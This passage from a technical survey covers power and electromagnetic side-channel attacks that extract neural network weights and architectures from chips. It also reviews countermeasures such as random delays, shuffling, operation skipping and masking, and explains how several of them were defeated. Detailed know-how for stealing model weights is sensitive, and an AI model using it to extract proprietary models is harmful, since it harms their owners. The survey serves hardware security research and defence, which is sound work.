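Unusual designs are more valuable and harder to identify. All the architecture attacks in the survey assumed that convolution filters were square. Horváth and colleagues recorded an FPGA accelerator running one layer with a 1×4 filter and another with a 2×2 filter. The traces looked very similar apart from a slight difference in duration, so an attacker who considered only square filters could mistake the 1×4 filter for the 2×2 one.

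### A long secret that is not random

If an attack on AES leaves two key bytes unknown, the attacker can try all 65,536 combinations and check each against a known encryption. The eight-layer network's weights amount to about 8.8 million bits, and an attacker missing a few thousand weights could not find them by exhaustive search. However, the work of recovering weights one at a time grows only in proportion to their number.

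An AES key should be uniformly random, but training gives weights a distinctive distribution, so an attacker has fewer candidates to consider for each weight. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues found that all the weights in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, were between $10^{-10}$ and 1 in size. They calculated that this leaves about 12.3 bits to guess per weight instead of 16.

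The distribution also matters when testing an attack, because random weights are a poor substitute for trained ones. BarraCUDA's target had random weights, so Qaiss and colleagues attacked two untrained versions of their eight-layer network, using 10,000 traces for each. In one, they drew the weights uniformly from between −5 and 5, and the values passing through the network grew until they exceeded the largest number the format can hold by the fourth layer. In the other, they used the small random weights that training normally starts with, and the values shrank towards zero. The attack failed completely from the fourth or fifth layer onwards in both versions, but got much deeper into the trained network.

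### Repetition with uneven value

AES uses its whole 128-bit key in the first round, so an attacker can ignore the later rounds. Each layer of a neural network has its own weights, so an attacker has to recover them layer by layer.

Within a layer, a convolution filter does reuse its weights at many positions in the image, which Kraken exploited to reduce the number of traces. Qaiss and colleagues found that, in a trained network, some positions are much more useful than others. A weight's input may be zero in nearly every trace at one position and vary widely at another. For each weight, their improved attack used the position with the most distinct input values. With 40,000 traces, the attack on VGG-11 failed when it used one fixed position but succeeded when it used the best position for each weight.

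Choosing which of a weight's multiplications to attack takes no extra work in a simulation with perfect alignment. On a real chip, the attacker would have to align the traces at a different moment for each choice. Fully connected layers offer no such choice, because each weight multiplies only one input per inference.

### Rounding makes neighbouring guesses collide

The AES S-box turns two key guesses that differ by one bit into two bytes with no obvious relationship. In a neural network, multiplication and addition give similar results for similar weight guesses, and rounding can make those results identical.

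A floating-point number resembles scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The 16-bit format stores a sign, an exponent and 10 fraction bits. Neighbouring numbers are about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2, and about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. After each operation, the chip rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. Two guesses of a weight collide when they lead to the same rounded partial sum, and even a perfect measurement of that sum cannot distinguish them.

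Qaiss and colleagues illustrate this with a toy format with only three fraction bits, where neighbouring numbers are 0.125 apart between 1 and 2, 0.25 apart between 2 and 4, and 0.5 apart between 4 and 8. The first four rows below are their cases, converted from binary. The fifth is an additional case with a larger running total.

| Calculation for two neighbouring guesses | Exact results | Extra bits dropped | Rounded to nearest |
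|---|---|---|---|
| 1.375 × 1 and 1.375 × 1.125 | 1.375 and 1.546875 | 1.375 and 1.5 | 1.375 and 1.5 |
| 1.375 × 1.5 and 1.375 × 1.625 | 2.0625 and 2.234375 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2.25 |
| 2.25 + 1.125 and 2.25 + 1.25 | 3.375 and 3.5 | 3.25 and 3.5 | 3.5 and 3.5 |
| 4.5 + 1.125 and 4.5 + 1.25 | 5.625 and 5.75 | 5.5 and 5.5 | 5.5 and 6 |
| 9 + 1.125 and 9 + 1.25 | 10.125 and 10.25 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |

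The researchers drop the extra bits to keep the example short. Their second and fourth cases produce collisions because the results fall where the numbers are further apart. Real hardware rounds to the nearest number and, in a tie, picks the one whose last bit is 0. This reverses the outcome in three of their four cases, so the example shows why spacing matters but not exactly when collisions occur. In the fifth case, the numbers are a whole unit apart and the guesses collide under either rule.

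In the 16-bit network, multiplication alone made the true weight collide with its closest neighbour for about 25% of inputs. Only this effect applies to the first weight in a filter, because the running total starts at zero. The collision rate was about 50% for the second weight and approached 100% for the last weights in long filters. The running total tends to grow as the chip adds more products, and the spacing between representable numbers grows with it. If a product is more than 4,096 times smaller than the total, adding it changes nothing, whatever the weight.

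This explains why some errors persist even with so many perfect traces. If two guesses lead to the same prediction in a fraction $c$ of traces, and the traces are independent, the chance that their predictions agree in all $T$ traces is $c^T$. If the predictions differ in only one trace out of 100,000 on average, the chance that the two guesses are still indistinguishable after 150,000 traces is $0.99999^{150{,}000}$, or about 22%.

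Counting bits creates two other ambiguities. Doubling a weight changes only the exponent of its product with an input. For the first weight in a filter, Qaiss and colleagues found that this changed the number of 1s in the product by at most one in at least 98% of cases. Perfect traces can still separate a weight from its double, but noise could easily hide the difference. *Guess My Weight* reports similar trouble telling the true weight from half or a quarter of it, though its attack overcame this. The chip in that experiment multiplied in software, with separate integer instructions for the sign, exponent and fraction, which may have given the attack more information.

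The other ambiguity is the sign of a filter's weights. If none of the filter's inputs is negative, reversing the sign of every weight changes the predicted number of 1s by a constant, which doesn't affect the correlation. With the bits-flipped model, the change mostly cancels out. The attacker can identify the correct sign from the errors that the wrong one causes. In the eight-layer network, a reversed sign in the last layer made the copy consistently misclassify one category, which a few labelled images would reveal. In VGG-11 and ResNet-18, a reversed filter gave poor correlations in the next layer.

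### Data vary less in deeper layers

CPA relies on differences between inputs. If the chip multiplies a weight by the same number in every trace, there is no variation to correlate with the measurements. Ciphers keep the data varied by scrambling it in every round. An image classifier instead discards details until images of the same category look alike, and its ReLU functions produce many zeros, so a weight in a deep layer may be multiplied by very few distinct values.

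Random inputs suit an attack on AES, but random pixels gave the highest error rates in nearly every layer of the eight-layer network. Natural images worked much better, especially in the deeper layers. From the fifth layer onwards, images that the network mostly misclassified worked less well than others. An attacker therefore needs to know something about the network's task and have suitable images.

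Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth, but their VGG-11 results imply that the growth slows, at least for approximate recovery. The second layer could be recovered approximately with 500 traces, the third with 1,000, the fourth with 2,000 and the fifth with 5,000. If the number had kept doubling, the eleventh layer would have needed about 320,000, but 20,000 were enough to match the whole network's accuracy. The comparison between networks rests on only two measured totals and one failure, and the three designs differ in more than depth.

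Factors other than depth also mattered. In the eight-layer network, errors disappeared faster in the third and fifth layers than in the second and fourth, and the final layer was easier than the one before it.

Attacks without CPA can also become harder with depth. According to Coqueret and colleagues, Ito and colleagues showed in 2025 that the number of queries needed to extract a network from its outputs alone can grow exponentially with depth, because some neurons rarely change state.

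### What counts as a successful copy

Decrypting with an AES key that has one wrong bit produces nonsense, but an extracted network with slightly wrong weights may still work well. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines two goals that are stricter than accuracy on the task or fidelity to the original's predictions. Exact extraction recovers the same architecture and weights, while functionally equivalent extraction produces a network that gives the same output as the original for every input.

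Inputs and outputs alone cannot show that a copy has exactly the same weights as the original, because many different sets of weights give the same behaviour. For example, an owner can rescale a ReLU neuron or reorder the neurons within a layer, then adjust the next layer to compensate. Traces can reveal more because they depend on the numbers the chip handles.

Checking a copy is also harder than checking a key. One or two known encryptions are enough to confirm an AES key. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Carlini and colleagues therefore use a looser standard. A copy $g$ of a network $f$ passes if, for an input $x$ drawn from a chosen set,

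$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

This allows errors of up to $\varepsilon$ in the output, and larger errors with a probability of at most $\delta$.

Qaiss and colleagues found that an attacker who only wants a working network could match the eight-layer network's accuracy with 5,000 perfect traces by using the bits-flipped model. The bits-set model needed 20,000 because it produces more identical predictions. Adversarial examples prepared on these copies fooled the original about as often as those prepared on an exact copy.

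The copies work despite their errors partly because what makes a weight hard to recover also makes its exact value less important. If two guesses for a weight produce the same partial sum, choosing the wrong one doesn't change the result for that input. In the most extreme case, some inputs to a fully connected layer of VGG-11 were always zero, so the attack could not recover the weights on those inputs, but those weights had no effect on the network's output.

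Rounding can also erase an error after it has occurred. The researchers changed one weight in a fourth-layer filter by the smallest possible amount and compared the later partial sums with the originals. Within a few steps, more than 80% of the sums were identical again. ReLU functions also removed some errors by turning both the correct and the incorrect value into zero.

Earlier research had suggested that networks were far less tolerant of errors in their weights. Horváth and colleagues simulated extraction errors by adding random noise to MobileNet's weights, and their survey reports that accuracy stayed above 77.8% only if the correlation between the copied and original weights was above 0.9994. That correlation corresponds to noise of about 3.5% of the weights' spread, whereas mistaking a 16-bit weight for an adjacent value usually changes it by less than 0.1%. The two results are therefore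 compatible, and the survey's warning still applies to attacks in which measurement noise causes larger errors.

An incomplete copy can also be useful. When an attack fails at a layer, the best guess's correlation no longer stands out from those of the other guesses, so the attacker knows where to stop. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the others on labelled images. The more layers they kept, the fewer images they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy, and the more often adversarial examples from the copy fooled the original. So even the failed attack on ResNet-18 has some value, though its computation would have cost more than $5,000 on rented machines.

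### The effect of realistic noise

Noise greatly increases the number of traces needed even for an approximate copy. With random noise with a standard deviation of 4 bit flips, the eight-layer network required about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. At 8 bit flips, it required about 400,000. At 16, even 800,000 were not enough.

To estimate the noise in a real attack, the researchers simulated BarraCUDA's experiment with random weights, random inputs and 12.24 million traces. They gave the attack the correct earlier weights at every step so mistakes could not spread. At a noise level of 850 bit flips, the attack recovered 85.76% of 864 first-layer weights and 76.39% of 288 second-layer weights, consistent with BarraCUDA's results. The calibration is indirect, but three of the researchers had also worked on BarraCUDA.

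The researchers then attacked a trained version of the same network, EfficientNet-B0, using natural images and letting errors spread. With the same noise level and number of traces, the attack recovered only 33.9% of the first-layer weights and 1.74% of the second-layer weights, or about 5 out of 288. These figures count only exact matches, so some of the other guesses may have been close, though the near-total failure in the second layer suggests that many were not. Because they changed the weights, the inputs and the treatment of errors together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

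The estimate also reflects one measurement setup. A better probe or leakage model would make the attack easier, though the researchers doubt that gradual improvements will be enough to recover whole networks.

### Integer networks

Qaiss and colleagues tested only floating-point networks because, they argue, mainstream models use 16-bit floating point. Many published attacks on edge hardware have targeted 8-bit integer networks, and the trace counts from the simulation may not apply to them. The Jetson Orin Nano, which Horvath and colleagues attacked in *BarraCUDA*, adds the products of 8-bit integers into a 32-bit total without rounding. Neighbouring guesses for a weight, $w$ and $w+1$, therefore give totals that differ by exactly the input $x$ and are equal only when $x$ is zero. The attacker also has far fewer candidates to consider per weight.

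However, integer arithmetic does not make the data in deeper layers more varied. ReLU still produces many zeros, and storing the results in 8 bits allows at most 256 distinct input values. Qaiss and colleagues think integer networks may be easier to extract, but leave the question to future work.

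## Random delays, shuffling and skipped operations as defences for neural networks

Hiding defences for neural networks mostly come from research on ciphers, but networks give designers more options. A neuron may perform thousands of multiplications, which can run in any order, whereas a round of AES has only 16 S-box lookups to rearrange. A network also tolerates small errors, so a chip can skip some operations and still give a useful answer. Researchers have used both properties to build defences, mainly for microcontrollers, but attackers who knew how the defences worked have since defeated several of them.

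### Random delays around activation functions

Batina and colleagues identified activation functions from their running times. To prevent this, Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023), in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, added a random delay to every activation function. They timed three functions on a 7 MHz microcontroller, using 2,000 random inputs for each.

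| Function | Average time without delay (range), ms | Average time with delay (range), ms |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.02 (0.02–0.02) | 6.31 (2.69–9.93) |
| Sigmoid | 0.45 (0.39–0.48) | 6.72 (3.11–10.01) |
| Tanh | 0.52 (0.44–0.60) | 6.81 (3.40–9.88) |

With the delay, the ranges overlap almost completely, so a single timing no longer identifies the function. But the averages differ by about as much as before. On average, sigmoid took 0.43 milliseconds longer than ReLU without the delay and 0.41 milliseconds longer with it. A delay that is independent of the function raises every average by the same amount, so an attacker can still tell the functions apart by averaging enough timings.

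The delay is much longer than the functions themselves, but multiplications and additions take up most of a large neuron's computing time. Each neuron in the final layer of VGG-19, an image-recognition network, has 4,096 inputs, and its arithmetic would take about 90 milliseconds on this chip. On that basis, Breier and colleagues estimate an overhead of roughly 3 to 11% per neuron. The overhead would be much larger for smaller neurons. With 100 inputs, the arithmetic takes about 2.3 milliseconds, so an average delay of 6.3 milliseconds would nearly quadruple the total time.

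Three years later, a team that included all four designers of this defence showed how to defeat it. In *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) added similar delays on a faster chip and built a template for each function from 10,000 timings. They could then identify an unknown function from about 2,000 further timings. Their figures suggest that far fewer would be enough. The functions' average timings were about half a standard deviation apart, so the average of 100 timings should identify the right function about 99% of the time.

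Their alternative is to make every function take the same time. They approximate tanh by a ratio of two polynomials, which always requires the same sequence of operations, and obtain sigmoid from the same calculation:

$$\text{sigmoid}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\left(\tfrac{x}{2}\right)\right)$$

ReLU needs no such calculation, so the program performs dummy arithmetic to match the others. All three functions then took exactly 88 clock cycles for every input tested. Before the change, ReLU had taken about 12 cycles, sigmoid 221 and tanh 403, so the defence slows ReLU but speeds up the other two. A version that also covers GELU and Swish, two functions common in newer networks, takes 108 cycles. The largest error in any function was about 0.001.

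This removes the timing leak but not the leaks through power use and electromagnetic emissions, which Tyvodar and colleagues did not study in the same depth. Coqueret and colleagues' attack, for example, used emissions from ReLU code that already ran in constant time. A fixed running time also keeps later operations aligned across traces, which makes CPA on the weights easier.

### Shuffling the multiplications

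Shuffling protects weights by performing a neuron's multiplications in a new random order for each input. The order does not affect the sum, apart from rounding, but each weight's multiplication falls at a different position in each trace.

If a neuron has $N$ weights and shuffling makes every order of its multiplications equally likely, a given multiplication falls at a given position in one trace out of $N$. An attack on the individual products then needs about $N^2$ times as many traces, by the inverse-square rule for misaligned traces. An attack on the partial sums is harder still, because each sum also depends on which weights came before.

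*BlackJack* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) claims that recovering one neuron with 64 shuffled weights would take about $4 \times 10^{78}$ years, because the weights have $64!$, or about $10^{89}$, possible orders. But CPA does not have to observe every order, and under the inverse-square rule, shuffling 64 weights multiplies the number of traces needed by only 4,096. The paper's experiment used too few traces to settle the matter. CPA recovered 16 unshuffled weights with 30 traces, so the rule predicts several thousand traces for the shuffled version, but the experiment used at most 1,000.

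Their more important result is an attack on software shuffling. Programs usually shuffle a list with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which works backwards through the list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one at or before its position. To choose from $n$ items, the program divides a large random number by $n$ and takes the remainder. Many small processors have no division circuit and divide by repeated shifting and subtracting, so the time and power they use depend on the numbers being divided. Ganesan and colleagues trained classifiers that recovered the random numbers from a single trace with 100% accuracy. The order can be worked out from these numbers, so they conclude that software shuffling adds no security.

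BlackJack, a proposed circuit, chooses the order without division. It splits the list into 16 parts and repeatedly picks one at random to supply its next item, keeping the items within each part in sequence. Adding the circuit to a small processor increases chip area by 2.5%, power by 3.3% and running time by 0.6%. It produces fewer orders than a full shuffle, and they are not equally likely. However long the list, the first item must come from the start of one of the 16 parts, so each of those items has a one in 16 chance of coming first. By the inverse-square rule, recovering the weights used in those items would take at most 256 times as many traces as without shuffling.

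A new circuit cannot help chips already in use, so Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, repaired the software version. Their program disguises the random number $r$ before dividing. It multiplies $r$ by a secret number $s$, adds a random multiple of $n$, takes the remainder $t$, and then removes the disguise with the inverse of $s$:

$$t = (rs + r'n) \bmod n, \qquad j = t\,s^{-1} \bmod n = r \bmod n$$

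Suppose $n$ is 7, $r$ is 10, $s$ is 3 and $r'$ is 2. The program divides 44 by 7 and gets a remainder of 2. The inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The program then multiplies 2 by 5 and gets a remainder of 3, the same remainder that 10 leaves. This last step multiplies without using division, so an attacker who observes the division sees only the disguised number.

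The researchers tested their version of shuffling on a microcontroller running a network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. CPA recovered a weight from a few hundred traces without shuffling, but failed even with 50,000 when the operations were shuffled. The attack still favoured the correct sign, though this may have been a coincidence, because the weight and most of the other values in the calculation were positive. For seven multiplications, the inverse-square rule predicts a 49-fold increase in the number of traces needed, to perhaps 15,000. Shuffling did better than that here, possibly because the weight at each position changes from trace to trace, which adds noise. The researchers give theoretical reasons why Ganesan and colleagues' attack should fail against their version, but they did not try it.

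A shuffled network takes 4 to 10% longer to run than an unprotected one and needs extra memory for two lists of secret numbers. Shuffling does not hide the architecture, because the neurons and their multiplications were as easy to count in the shuffled traces as in the originals.

Parallel hardware leaves less to shuffle, because simultaneous operations have no order. Brosch and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling for small accelerators that perform fewer than 15 calculations at once. They expect it to help against local probes too, since an attacker who isolates one unit still gets misaligned traces. *ShuffleV* (2025) describes a general-purpose processor with built-in shuffling, which its designers tested with correlation attacks on both AES and a neural network.

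### Skipping operations at random

*MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that an image classifier can often recognise an image with pixels missing. For each image, the chip ignores a random selection of pixels and skips the first-layer multiplications that use them. Skipping one multiplication makes all the later ones happen earlier. It also changes the partial sums, which the attacker can then no longer predict. The defence covers only the first layer because attacks on later layers need the first layer's outputs.

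If the chip keeps each pixel with probability $p$, then recovering the $j$-th weight requires

$$R = \frac{1}{p^2 \, \max(p,\,1-p)^{2(j-1)}}$$

times as many traces as before. When $p$ is one half, this simplifies to $4^j$, so the fifth weight already needs 1,024 times as many. On a microcontroller, measurements from 100,000 traces closely matched the formula.

Random skipping reduces accuracy, so Ding and colleagues developed a second version that never skips the most important pixels, usually those near the centre of the image. With 30% of pixels skipped, the accuracy of MobileNetV2 on small colour images fell by 3.5% in relative terms, or by 1.7% when the most important 40% of pixels were exempt. The exemption raised the extra running time from 0.3% to 0.6%, far below the 18% they cite for an earlier shuffling defence. But they measured the leakage only for the version without exemptions,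 and their analysis of an attacker who knows about the defence is only theoretical.

*Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) attacked the version with exemptions. Since the original code was not public, the researchers wrote their own implementation for a microcontroller and used it to protect the first layer of a small network. They targeted 35 weights, seven in each of five neurons, of which 25 were important. Without the defence, standard CPA recovered 34 of the 35 weights from 50,000 traces. With it, the same attack recovered only 3 of the 25 important weights. When the researchers accounted for the skipping, they recovered 24 of the 25 from the same traces. The one they missed was also the one that standard CPA had failed to recover from the unprotected network.

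The defence failed because whether it skips a pixel depends on that pixel's importance. The chip handles important and unimportant pixels differently, which is visible in the trace. It also processes every important pixel in the same order in every run, so random skipping changes only the timing of these operations. Exempting important pixels from skipping preserves accuracy but leaves the most valuable weights least protected.

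Casalino and colleagues argue that rewriting the program to treat both kinds of pixel alike would not solve the problem, because skipped operations would still look different from executed ones, and the pixels that the chip never skips would stand out over many runs. They did not test this. They also gave the attack the correct earlier weights at each step, which makes recovery easier, but they did so in all three conditions.

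The attack also recovered all ten of the unimportant weights it targeted. Each of these came just before an important weight, and the chip was still leaking information about one weight while it processed the next.

### Noise designed to mislead an attacker

Noise defences run extra circuits whose power draw obscures the signal. These are often ring oscillators, small loops of logic gates that switch continuously. Mohammadi and colleagues describe noise as simple and effective but say it uses a lot of energy. An attacker can reduce random noise by averaging traces.

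Yan, Chang and Zhang (2023), in *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks*, instead calculate which noise would most disrupt the attack. Their defence, AIAShield, protects the architecture of a network running on a shared FPGA from an attacker who uses another neural network to interpret the traces. The noise turns the traces into adversarial examples for that network. The defender can choose noise that makes the recovered architecture as different as possible from the real one, or noise that leads the attacker to a design that performs badly. The second option is useful because a different architecture may work just as well as the original.

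The defender does not know which network the attacker uses, so they have to design the noise against a substitute. Yan and colleagues report that this noise also misled other attack networks and reduced extraction accuracy more than random noise did. The protection still depends on how the attacker trained their network, since training on adversarial examples is a common way to make a network resist them.

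Yan and colleagues also claim that clock misalignment cannot stop attacks that use neural networks, because a convolutional network can recognise a pattern wherever it appears. Hound's success supports this claim for locating a cipher. But a changing clock also stretches the pattern, and Zoni and colleagues' neural network rarely recovered a key when the clock was changing.

### What a leakage test can show

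A leakage test looks for statistical differences between two groups of measurements without trying to recover a secret. The usual method is Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of the groups. With $n$ measurements in each group, averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, and standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar x - \bar y}{\sqrt{s_x^2/n + s_y^2/n}}$$

By convention, an absolute value above 4.5 counts as evidence of leakage. Noise alone exceeds that threshold about seven times in a million.

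Breier and colleagues' random delays passed this test. For each activation function, they compared 5,000 timings for one fixed input with 5,000 for random inputs, and the statistic stayed below 4.5. However, the test checked whether the timing still depended on the input. Tyvodar and colleagues found the leak by comparing the functions with one another.

The test also used too few timings to show much about whether the input still affected them. With 5,000 timings per group, it can reliably detect only differences larger than about 9% of the standard deviation. The delayed timings ranged over about 7 milliseconds, so their standard deviation was probably between 1 and 2 milliseconds, which would put the smallest reliably detectable difference at 0.09 milliseconds or more. Without the delay, every tanh timing was within about 0.08 milliseconds of the average. The defence was therefore likely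 to pass even if the input affected the timing as much as before.

A t-test can also miss leakage that does not change the average. Readings of 9 and 11 have the same average as readings of 5 and 15, although their spread is very different. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, propose the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the whole distributions. It sorts all $2n$ measurements by size and counts how many of the $i$ smallest come from the first group. If that number is $M_i$, the statistic is

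$$A^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{2n-1} \frac{(2M_i - i)^2}{i\,(2n-i)}$$

When both groups follow the same distribution, about half of the $i$ smallest measurements come from each group, so the terms in brackets stay close to zero.

The researchers tried both tests on a microcontroller that shuffled its multiplications and inserted a random delay, or jitter, before each one. It computed a single neuron of a network for recognising handwritten digits. In one comparison, with 850 traces per group, the t-test found nothing, while the Anderson–Darling statistic exceeded its threshold at two samples. This is weak evidence by itself, because chance alone would produce about 0.4 such results on average across the 120,000 samples in each trace. For all three pairs of inputs tested, however, the Anderson–Darling statistic exceeded its threshold by a much wider margin than the t-test did, which is stronger evidence.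 Since the chip used shuffling and jitter together, the experiment does not show how much either contributed.

A later version of the study tested whether an attacker could exploit the detected leakage in a network protected by shuffling alone. The researchers ran CPA on up to 50,000 traces at the moments where each test had found the strongest leakage. CPA eventually ranked the correct exponent of a weight first at the moments chosen by the Anderson–Darling test, but lower at those chosen by the t-test. The exponent is only part of one weight and gives its size to within a factor of two, but Puškáč and colleagues' standard attack on a shuffled network had failed to recover the exponent with the same number of traces.

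MACPruning likewise resisted standard CPA but not an attack adapted to it. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence for a defence unless the attacker knew how the defence worked and tried to undo its effects.

### The cost of masking a network

Masking has security proofs that hiding lacks, but it adds much more overhead. The device must compute each weighted sum on several random shares, and it cannot compute functions such as ReLU by simply processing each share separately. Casalino and colleagues report that the overhead grows quadratically.

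MaskedNet, an early design from 2020, masked only part of a network. According to Puškáč and colleagues, it took twice as long as the unprotected version and needed 2.7 times as many of the FPGA's lookup tables. Its successor, BoMaNet, masked the whole network and needed 5.9 times the area. Puškáč and colleagues report that BoMaNet slowed the network by a factor of 3.5, but Breier and colleagues report an increase in running time of only 3.5%. Breier and colleagues also describe a design that uses a related technique, threshold implementation, and needs 64% more area and 5.5 times the energy. Ding and colleagues cite a 127% increase in clock cycles for another masked network.

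These figures come from different networks and chips, so they do not give an exact ratio between masking and hiding, but most are far above the 4 to 10% extra time for secure software shuffling. A proof also holds only under its assumptions about what the chip leaks. Puškáč and colleagues report that researchers later used power leakage caused by heat to break a masked design of the same kind as ModuloNET, a more efficient successor to BoMaNet.

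## Ordinary and randomised frequency scaling on AI accelerators

Random delays, shuffling, skipping and masking do not change the clock frequency. Many chips that run neural networks already vary it to save energy and avoid overheating. This ordinary frequency scaling resembles a randomised clock, but it affects an attacker differently and can itself leak information.

### How the two kinds differ

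*Hot Pixels* (Taneja, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes how ordinary frequency scaling works on modern processors and GPUs. A small controller on the chip chooses among allowed pairs of voltage and frequency. The fast cores of Apple's M1 chip, for example, have 15 such pairs, from 600 to 3,204 MHz. The controller raises the frequency when there is work to do and lowers it, which is called throttling, when power or temperature reaches a limit.

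The frequency therefore depends on the workload. The researchers ran single instructions in a loop on a fanless M1 laptop, starting from idle at room temperature. The chip began to throttle after about 300 seconds of writing to memory, but only after about 3,000 seconds of integer multiplication. It then settled into a steady state. If a chip that runs the same network repeatedly behaves likewise, its frequency will vary little between traces.

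A randomised clock changes frequency regardless of the workload. The one that Galli, Guarisco and colleagues tested did so every few tens of microseconds. Ordinary scaling is usually slower. Wang and Paccagnella report in *Hertzbleed* that processor frequency follows power consumption over milliseconds. The first network layer in BarraCUDA's attack took about 40 microseconds, so about 25 such layers could run at a single frequency if the clock changed once a millisecond.

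In *A New Power Analysis Attack and a Countermeasure in Embedded Systems*, Chai and Kang present an attack on ordinary scaling that first identifies the voltages and frequencies in use and then recovers the cipher key. They were responding to some research on embedded systems that had claimed ordinary scaling was a natural defence against power analysis. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* points out that each frequency is usually paired with one voltage, so an attacker who detects the frequency also knows the voltage. Random scaling has the same weakness if it draws from a list of fixed pairs.

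### Frequency as a source of leakage

Programmers often protect ciphers by writing constant-time code, which takes the same number of clock cycles whatever the data. A program that runs for $n$ cycles at frequency $f$ takes $n/f$ seconds, so its running time is constant only if the frequency is too. Three billion cycles take 1 second at 3 GHz and about 3 milliseconds longer at 2.99 GHz.

Hertzbleed, a family of attacks published in 2022, exploits this gap. Under certain conditions, data-dependent changes in power draw cause the controller to change the frequency, which changes how long the program takes. An attacker can measure that time over a network, without access to the chip or its power readings. The researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, reports that they recovered the full key from constant-time versions of SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, by sending it specially chosen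 messages. They confirmed the effect on several generations of Intel and AMD processors. Mathematicians later broke SIKE by other means, but in 2023 the Hertzbleed researchers extended their attack to two more cryptosystems, ECDSA and Classic McEliece.

Lattice-based cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, can leak in the same way. In *Hints from Hertz*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied the number theoretic transform, which takes up much of these schemes' running time. Some inputs make the transform handle values with fewer bits set to 1, which changes the processor's frequency. According to the survey by Sanjaya and colleagues, the targets were NTTRU and a basic version of Kyber without the usual protection against attackers who choose the messages to be decrypted.

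Taneja and colleagues found that the frequency, power and temperature of Arm processors and GPUs depend on both the instructions and the data. They used this to attack web browsers. A malicious page applied a demanding graphical filter to content from another site, and the chip throttled by an amount that depended on the colour of each pixel. The page could then reconstruct the image by timing the filter. In a separate attack, they used bursts in the frequency and power of an Apple GPU to identify which website a user was visiting.

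Keeping the frequency constant does not remove such leakage, because the information can still appear in the power draw. The researchers showed this by running integer addition and floating-point addition instructions on computers with the same M1 chip but different cooling. Each cell gives the average for integer addition, then for floating-point addition.

| Computer | Frequency, GHz | Power, W | Temperature, °C |
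|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air, no fan | 3.0, 2.8 | 14.0, 10.9 | 90.6, 91.7 |
| MacBook Air on a cooling pad | 3.2, 3.1 | 14.8, 12.4 | 77.8, 84.3 |
| MacBook Pro, with fans | 3.2, 3.2 | 14.6, 12.3 | 66.5, 70.3 |
| Mac Mini, with larger fans | 3.2, 3.2 | 13.7, 11.8 | 44.3, 46.9 |

On the two machines with fans, the frequency no longer distinguished the instructions, but the power draw still differed by about 2 watts.

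The clearest evidence that clock frequency leaks information about neural networks is Gao and colleagues' recovery of architectures from an Intel processor's clock readings. None of these studies tried to recover a network's weights. A frequency that changes over milliseconds reflects the combined power of a great many multiplications, so it is far more useful for finding a layer's size than for finding a single weight. The key recovery from SIKE shows that small secrets can still leak this way when an attacker can make the data affect a long stretch of computation.

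### The clocks in published attacks on neural networks

*BarraCUDA*, by Horvath and colleagues, lists the clock frequencies of the devices targeted in earlier attacks on neural network weights, including Joud and colleagues' 2022 attack on a microcontroller and Gongye and colleagues' 2024 attack on an FPGA accelerator. The table adds the clock frequencies that other studies report.

| Attack | Hardware | Clock | Target of the attack |
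|---|---|---|---|
| Brosch and colleagues | FPGA | 1 MHz | Weights |
| *Guess My Weight* | Microcontroller | 7.37 MHz | One weight |
| Batina and colleagues | Two microcontrollers | 20 and 84 MHz | Architecture and weights |
| Yoshida and colleagues | FPGA | 25 MHz | Weights |
| Joud and colleagues | Microcontroller | 100 MHz | Weights |
| Gongye and colleagues | FPGA accelerator | 320 MHz | Weights |
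| Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | 500 MHz | Architecture |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | 625 MHz | Weights |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | 920 MHz | Weights |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*, near the chip | Jetson Orin Nano | 920 MHz | Weights |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*, at a distance | Nvidia RTX 4090 | 2,565 MHz, rising to 2,865 MHz | Weights |
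| Gao and colleagues | Intel processor | Varied with ordinary scaling | Architecture |

BarraCUDA ran both boards at their highest supported frequency, as reported in the paper. *Kraken* used a higher frequency on the same model of board, possibly because a later software update had raised the limit.

Google does not disclose the clock of the Edge TPU. Kurian and colleagues inferred it from a strong peak at 500 MHz in the chip's emissions and checked it against the advertised speed of 4 trillion operations a second. If the chip has a grid of 64 by 64 multipliers, as earlier research suggests, and each performs one multiplication and one addition per cycle, then

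$$64 \times 64 \times 2 \times 500{,}000{,}000 \approx 4.1 \text{ trillion}$$

### What a fixed clock implies

A fixed clock removes one source of misalignment, so an attack may need more traces on a chip whose clock changes than it needed at a fixed setting. But a fixed setting does not guarantee a perfectly regular clock. BarraCUDA succeeded on Jetson boards whose clocks were unstable even at their highest setting. Gao and colleagues' attack worked while ordinary scaling was changing the clock, although it targeted whole layers rather than individual multiplications.

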